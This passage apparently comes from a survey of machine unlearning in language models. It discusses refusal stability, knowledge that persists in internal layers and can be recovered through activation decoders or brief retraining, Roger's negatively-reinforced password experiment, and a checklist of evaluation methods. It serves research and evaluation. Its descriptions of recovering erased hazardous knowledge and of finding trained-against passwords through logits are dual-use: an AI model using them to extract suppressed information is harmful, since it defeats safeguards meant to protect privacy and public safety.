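ReVa's refusals are much more stable than those from refusal training. On multiple-choice questions, however, ReVa's RMU version chose "I don't know" slightly less often than RMU alone. The second question is also an easy test, because "Yes" counts as standing by the refusal, so a model that tends to say yes to anything would pass. Differences among the lowest refusal rates mean little, since the program that detects refusals mislabels about 2.3% of other replies as refusals.

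Stable refusals don't prove self-knowledge either. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the direction used in this kind of unlearning affects behaviour on unrelated tasks. A direction associated with truthfulness raised two 7-billion-parameter models' scores on multiple-choice truthfulness questions by an average of 6.6 points, while a random direction raised them by less than half a point. A direction associated with positive sentiment made one model label 45% of negative film reviews as positive, up from 13%. A refusal direction will presumably produce refusals in the same way, whether or not the model has the fact.

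The two standards in this section also conflict. A model that never saw the data would confidently say that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a dermatologist, which is perfect unlearning by FADE but dishonest by Gu and colleagues' definition. A model that always refuses is honest by that definition but falls short of perfect unlearning by FADE. For hazardous biology, a refusal is probably better, because an invented answer could mislead someone. For a privacy request, however, a refusal about one person suggests that this person asked for deletion.

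### Knowledge that remains inside

A model's output depends on its last layers, so training can change the output while leaving the knowledge in earlier layers. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) tested 398 public unlearned models made with eight methods. It gave each model questions that point to a forgotten subject without naming it, then translated activations from the middle and later layers into words. If a word for the subject appears among the top candidates, the model still has access to it. The paper scores how often this happens on a scale set by the original model and one retrained without the forgotten data. Most of the models scored well above the retrained level, including some that had passed the standard tests of forgetting and utility.

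*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains a small decoder to write out the forgotten text from the activations at each layer. On the TOFU, WMDP and MUSE (books and news) benchmarks, the decoder recovered suppressed content after various unlearning methods. A model can therefore fail every multiple-choice question and still have activations from which the answers can be decoded. A trained decoder needs a control, because it could learn some of the answers itself. Training the same decoder on a model that never saw the data would show how much the decoder learns that way.

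Earlier studies also suggest that unlearning leaves information in the model. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) describes one that found that unlearning by fine-tuning mostly changed how strongly the final layers used stored information and left the information itself intact. Most of these studies did not use a common score, so it is hard to say which method leaves the most information behind.

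Unlearning may sometimes remove knowledge from a model's internal layers as well as from its answers. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) changed a model at different depths and used the logit lens to read answers from its middle layers. Changing the deep layers left the knowledge readable. Changing layer 2 did broad damage, and recall of facts the model was meant to retain fell from 30.05% to 3.47% in Hindi. Changing a well-chosen layer in between reduced recall of the forgotten facts to 1.50% in English and 1.18% in Hindi, while recall of retained facts in Hindi was still 29.64%. This is the best such result covered here, but the logit lens can miss information that a trained decoder would find.

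Differences in activations do not always mean that knowledge remains. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, a study of image classifiers, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove that two models can give identical outputs with different internal representations. One of their unlearned models never recognised the forgotten class and was right 98.98% of the time on the rest. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, its representations of the forgotten images scored 0.52 against retrained models, which scored 0.80 against one another. Such a difference could come from remaining knowledge or from damage. A more direct test for remaining knowledge is to see whether brief training restores it. Tang and Khanna trained a SimNPO model on 40 of the forgotten examples, and within 32 steps it had closed 53% of the gap to the model before unlearning. Their added term slowed the recovery, but by 64 steps the models with and without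 it had recovered about equally.

### Passwords learned from negative examples

Unlearning starts with text the model already knows. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, asked whether a model could learn something new from text that it met only as a negative example. The model, Pythia-160M, has 160 million parameters, and the text consisted of passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn from 26 possible tokens. A word before each password told the model which rule applied:

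| Password | After "regular" | After "reverse" |
|---|---|---|
| Random, never repeated | Trained to write it | No training |
| Negative, 95% of the list | Trained to avoid it | Trained to write it |
| Negative, held out, 5% of the list | Trained to avoid it | No training |

Roger trained the model in three phases, starting with random passwords until it did as well as possible without memorising any. He then used DPO to train it to prefer random passwords to the 2,560 negative ones, each of which appeared 60 times. A model can only produce a particular string less often than other random strings if it has stored something about that string. In the last phase, the model learned to write most of the negative passwords after "reverse", while the earlier kinds of training continued.

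Roger then measured the probability the model gave to the 128 held-out passwords after "reverse". At its peak, the average probability per token was about 4.35%, which is 13% higher than chance (1/26, or 3.85%). Over 16 tokens, this makes a whole password about seven times as likely as chance. Its probability is still only about 1 in 6 × 10²¹, so in practice sampling from the model would never produce one.

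The effect is small but probably real, since it appeared consistently across eight runs (p < 0.0003). Taking the highest point of each run biases the result upwards, but random passwords measured the same way stayed slightly below chance. So training against a text can store information about it in the model, and later training can make the model use that information in a context where it never learned to write the text.

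Roger built the experiment to produce this effect, so the result doesn't show that it happens in ordinary training. The last phase directly taught the model to reverse its behaviour on 95% of the list. In *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, a blog post on the same work, Roger calls the setting a worst-case toy. The effect appeared only in some models, only when less than 25% of the negative passwords were held out, and only when the two prefixes were used and half of the network was frozen. The post describes the frozen half as the second in one place and the first in another. The effect was also temporary and occurred during the last phase.

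The post describes a simpler leak that needs no such training. Someone who can read a model's logits can look for tokens with unusually low scores, so training a model against a real password could help an attacker find it. Scholten and colleagues later found this kind of trace in multiple-choice answers after NPO.

### Measurements to use together

- **Gibberish and repetition on the forgotten questions:** these catch broken text that gets full marks for forgetting.
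- **The same checks on unrelated questions, with accuracy:** these catch damage that has spread, as with SCRN.
- **Several wordings of each question and answer, with a judge comparing meaning:** this catches rephrased answers, and memorised sentences that a paraphrase would miss.
- **A follow-up after each refusal, and a shuffled "I don't know" option with an irrelevant control:** these catch refusals that give way and models that merely prefer one position.
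- **A comparison of sampled replies with those of a retrained model, where one exists:** this catches fluent replies that an ignorant model would hardly ever give, and correct answers that have become suspiciously improbable.
- **A readout of the activations and a brief attempt at retraining, each with a retrained model as a control:** these catch knowledge that the output no longer shows.
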